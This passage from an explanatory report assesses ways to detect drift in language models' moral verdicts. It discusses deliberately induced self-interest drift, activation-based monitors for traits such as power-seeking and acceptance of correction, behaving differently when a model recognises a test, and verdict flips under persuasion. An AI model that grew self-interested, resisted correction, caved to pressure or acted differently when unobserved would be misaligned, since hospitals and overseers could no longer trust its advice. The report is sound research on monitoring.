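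A hospital's AI assistant could pass a test with reasoning on, then give worse advice after someone switches reasoning off to save money, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

#### How small a change it can detect

Kaplan put an upper limit of 3 points on any undetected change in the 75 per cent model's self-interest rate with reasoning on. This limit applies only to the setting tested.

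Kaplan also calculates the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80 per cent of the time. This is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the usual 5 per cent test and 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance of detection. For self-interest, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and 6.5 to 11 points in the other settings, where answers varied more. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. A better classifier would help much less, because the classifier caused only 2 to 16 per cent of the variation.

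An overall score is not enough because it can hide a large change in a single disposition. In a preliminary run, the fully harmful training lowered the aligned rate across seven dispositions combined by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but it lowered the rate for self-interest by about 18 points.

Changes could cancel out within a disposition too. If a model became more self-interested on ten questions and less so on ten others, its average might stay the same, as the pipeline's index does when two scores swap. Unlike the pipeline, Kaplan's instrument uses fixed questions, so a tester could compare answers one question at a time. But each question has only 12 answers per model, from six paraphrases asked twice. With a Bonferroni correction for 30 questions, Fisher's exact test would flag a question that started with 12 aligned answers only if the number fell to 4 or fewer. A tester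 would need many more answers per question to look for reversals on single questions.

#### Dispositions and moral verdicts

Kaplan's instrument measures dispositions such as self-interest, not moral verdicts in general. Kaplan chose questions whose aligned answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute, so a fall in the aligned rate is clearly bad. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about the missed multivitamin, so a model that becomes less willing to recommend a report in that case may have become worse, or it may have stopped being too strict.

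Kaplan also caused all of the drift on purpose, in two small models, and did not test a provider's updates. A hospital rarely has a second copy of the model that went through the same update without the suspect training data. Without one, it could detect a change but not attribute it to harmful content.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they resembled tests, but answers to the more test-like questions about self-interest did not drift more or less than answers to the others.

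### Readings from inside the model

A developer with access to a model's weights can look for changes that do not appear in its answers. Kaplan did this with code from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). Their method finds a direction in the model's internal activity for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, sycophancy and confidence.

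To find the direction for harmlessness, for example, they combine each of 30 questions with five instructions that tell the model to be safe and five that remove its safety limits. They record the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, just before it answers. The direction runs from the average activation under the instructions that remove safety limits to the average under the safe ones. After fine-tuning, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and measure how far its average activation has moved along each of the seven directions. They then use a statistical model to predict from these seven movements how often the fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers.

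Nghiem and colleagues calibrated this monitor on four training datasets and tested it on 468 snapshots taken during training on three others. They called a snapshot dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed about four of the 217 dangerous snapshots (1.8 per cent) and raised false alarms on about five of the 251 safe ones (2.0 per cent). These error rates are low, but the snapshots came from only 36 training runs, and most of the safe ones came from runs on a single dataset. Other kinds of harmless training might cause more false alarms, and the researchers say the monitor may need recalibrating when the training method or the model changes.

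In Kaplan's experiment, the internal readings detected drift that the model's answers did not show when reasoning was on. At the 75 per cent dose, Qwen's power-seeking reading and its answers about self-interest with reasoning off had both moved 71 per cent as far as they did in the fully harmful model. However, training on correct medical advice had already moved this reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model's answers about self-interest worse. A large movement is therefore evidence that training has changed the model, but not that the change is harmful.

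The full pattern of readings is more informative than the distance moved along the main line of drift. Nghiem and colleagues describe two Llama runs that had moved almost equally far along this line, although 4 per cent of answers were misaligned in one run and 29 per cent in the other. The seven readings together distinguished the two runs.

None of the seven traits corresponds to a verdict on a scenario, so a hospital could not learn from the readings that the advice on multivitamins had reversed. Nghiem and colleagues propose that developers use the readings, which take few resources, as an early warning to decide when to run more demanding tests of behaviour. A battery of moral scenarios could be one of those tests.

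### Moral reasoning trajectories

Another approach tracks the kinds of reasons a model gives on the way to its verdict. Fan Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, call this sequence a moral reasoning trajectory. They had models reason in four steps, and a second model divided 100 points at each step among five ethical frameworks: Kantian duty, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories based on agreement between people. The leading framework changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58 per cent of the time, and only 16 to 18 per cent of trajectories kept the same one throughout.

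From these labels, the researchers calculate Moral Representation Consistency, or MRC:

$$\text{MRC} = \frac{\text{Stability} + (1 - \text{FDR}) + (1 - H_{\text{norm}})}{3}.$$

Stability is the share of steps led by the trajectory's most common framework. The framework drift rate (FDR) is the share of moves on which the leading framework changes. $H_{\text{norm}}$ measures how evenly the points are spread over the five frameworks, where 1 is perfectly even.

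Suppose duty leads the first, second and fourth steps, and consequences lead the third. Stability is 3/4, and the leading framework changes on two of the three moves between steps, so 1 − FDR is 1/3. The points are usually spread quite evenly, so assume $H_{\text{norm}}$ is 0.93. MRC is then (0.75 + 0.33 + 0.07) / 3, or about 0.38. If duty had led all four steps, MRC would be about 0.69.

The word "representation" is misleading, because the calculation uses only the labels on the written steps. In a separate analysis of two open models, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the mix of frameworks from the models' internal activations. The classifiers' error was 14 to 23 per cent lower than the error from always guessing the average mix.

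#### What the coherence rating establishes

The first version of the paper presented MRC as validated, citing a correlation of 0.715 between its values and another model's coherence ratings for 180 trajectories. In the current version, the correlation is 0.961 over 113 trajectories, but Huang and colleagues no longer treat it as independent evidence. The rating model saw the framework label for each step and was instructed to rate trajectories highly if they kept to one framework. MRC also scores such trajectories highly, so the two scores were bound to agree. The correlation shows that both apply the labels consistently, but not whether the reasoning is coherent.

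The correlation rose because the researchers corrected two errors. A fault in the code had given a perfect stability score to 1,987 of the 3,596 trajectories even though their leading framework changed. Some ratings were also for text from a different model, or for a mix of two models' reasoning. Human annotators considered a change of framework logically justified in 94 per cent of 90 judgements, so a change that lowers MRC does not necessarily make the reasoning incoherent.

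Keeping to one framework may not be desirable. In an experiment with six models and 100 scenarios, answers matched the benchmark's labels 60.8 per cent of the time when the models reasoned in steps and could mix frameworks, and 53.4 per cent when they had to use only one. A model can also keep to one framework and still reverse its verdict, and its MRC could stay the same. For example, in March it might appeal at every step to the duty to protect patients and recommend a report, then in September appeal at every step to the duty of loyalty to colleagues and recommend silence.

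The researchers tested whether steadier reasoning goes with steadier verdicts under pressure. They took 20 trajectories that kept to one framework and 20 that did not, and followed each with three persuasive messages, such as a claim that leading ethicists disagreed with the model. The model reported changing its judgement in 41 of 60 cases where it had kept to one framework, and in 53 of 60 where it had not.

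The researchers calculated the reported p-value of 0.015 as if all 120 cases were independent, though the cases come from only 40 trajectories. The counts also include judgements that the model merely modified. The researchers grouped the trajectories by how often the framework changed, not by MRC, so the experiment does not directly test whether MRC predicts flips. It also included no repeat testing at a later date.

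### What a detector would have to show

GPT-4o's "yes" answers to a trolley question fell sharply within nine days while the model's version label stayed the same, which makes the drop a useful test case for monitoring. A monitor that scored the replies for toxicity and topic could easily miss the drop. Counting only "yes" and "no" answers might also be misleading, because *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* also found that GPT-4o often avoided engaging with the question, and that it answered "yes" every time under another wording. A detector therefore has to distinguish a change in verdict from a change in willingness to answer.

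Each system would need different evidence before a hospital could use it to detect unexplained reversals.

| System | What it would need to show |
|---|---|
| Moral Consistency Pipeline | It records verdicts on fixed scenarios, and its stability score falls when individual verdicts reverse |
| Moral Anchor System | It works on a language model's verdicts, raises far fewer false alarms, and responds to changed values even when it is certain of them |
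| Kaplan's instrument | It detects reversals on single scenarios, including disputed ones, after a provider's own updates |
| Trait readings | Movements in the readings predict which verdicts have changed |
| MRC | People who cannot see the labels agree with its ratings, and changes in it accompany reversals |

Even this evidence would show only that a system detects reversals. None of the five systems checks whether a reason accounts for the change, so each would also need to run the generality and counterfactual tests or have human reviewers apply them.

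Kaplan's idea of a known dose suggests how to test the whole process. A researcher could take an open model and a set of 200 scenarios, and prepare three versions of the model. The researcher would leave the first unchanged, train the second to reverse its verdicts on 20 scenarios chosen at random, and train the third to follow a principle, published in advance, that reverses 20 verdicts and also applies to new cases. One such principle might be that nurses need not report errors that could not have harmed anyone.

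A good detector would flag almost nothing in the first version and most of the reversals in the other two, classifying those in the second as unexplained and those in the third as explained. Reviewers should not know which version they are judging, because they may otherwise find reasons where they expect them. The researcher would also have to measure each version's verdicts thoroughly beforehand, since training on 20 scenarios may change the model's answers to others.

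Huang's battery of dilemmas already provides part of this test. It measures moral stances directly, using 24 forms of rating question for each dilemma. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model's stance typically varied by about 0.14 between equivalent forms, so a tester should use the same forms on both dates to avoid mistaking this variation for drift.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* suggests how often an apparently unchanged model would trigger a false alarm. When the researchers replayed prompts to ten models on the same day, none of 30 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and a repeat a month later found hardly any. Neither study planted reversals, so they can't show how many a detector would miss.
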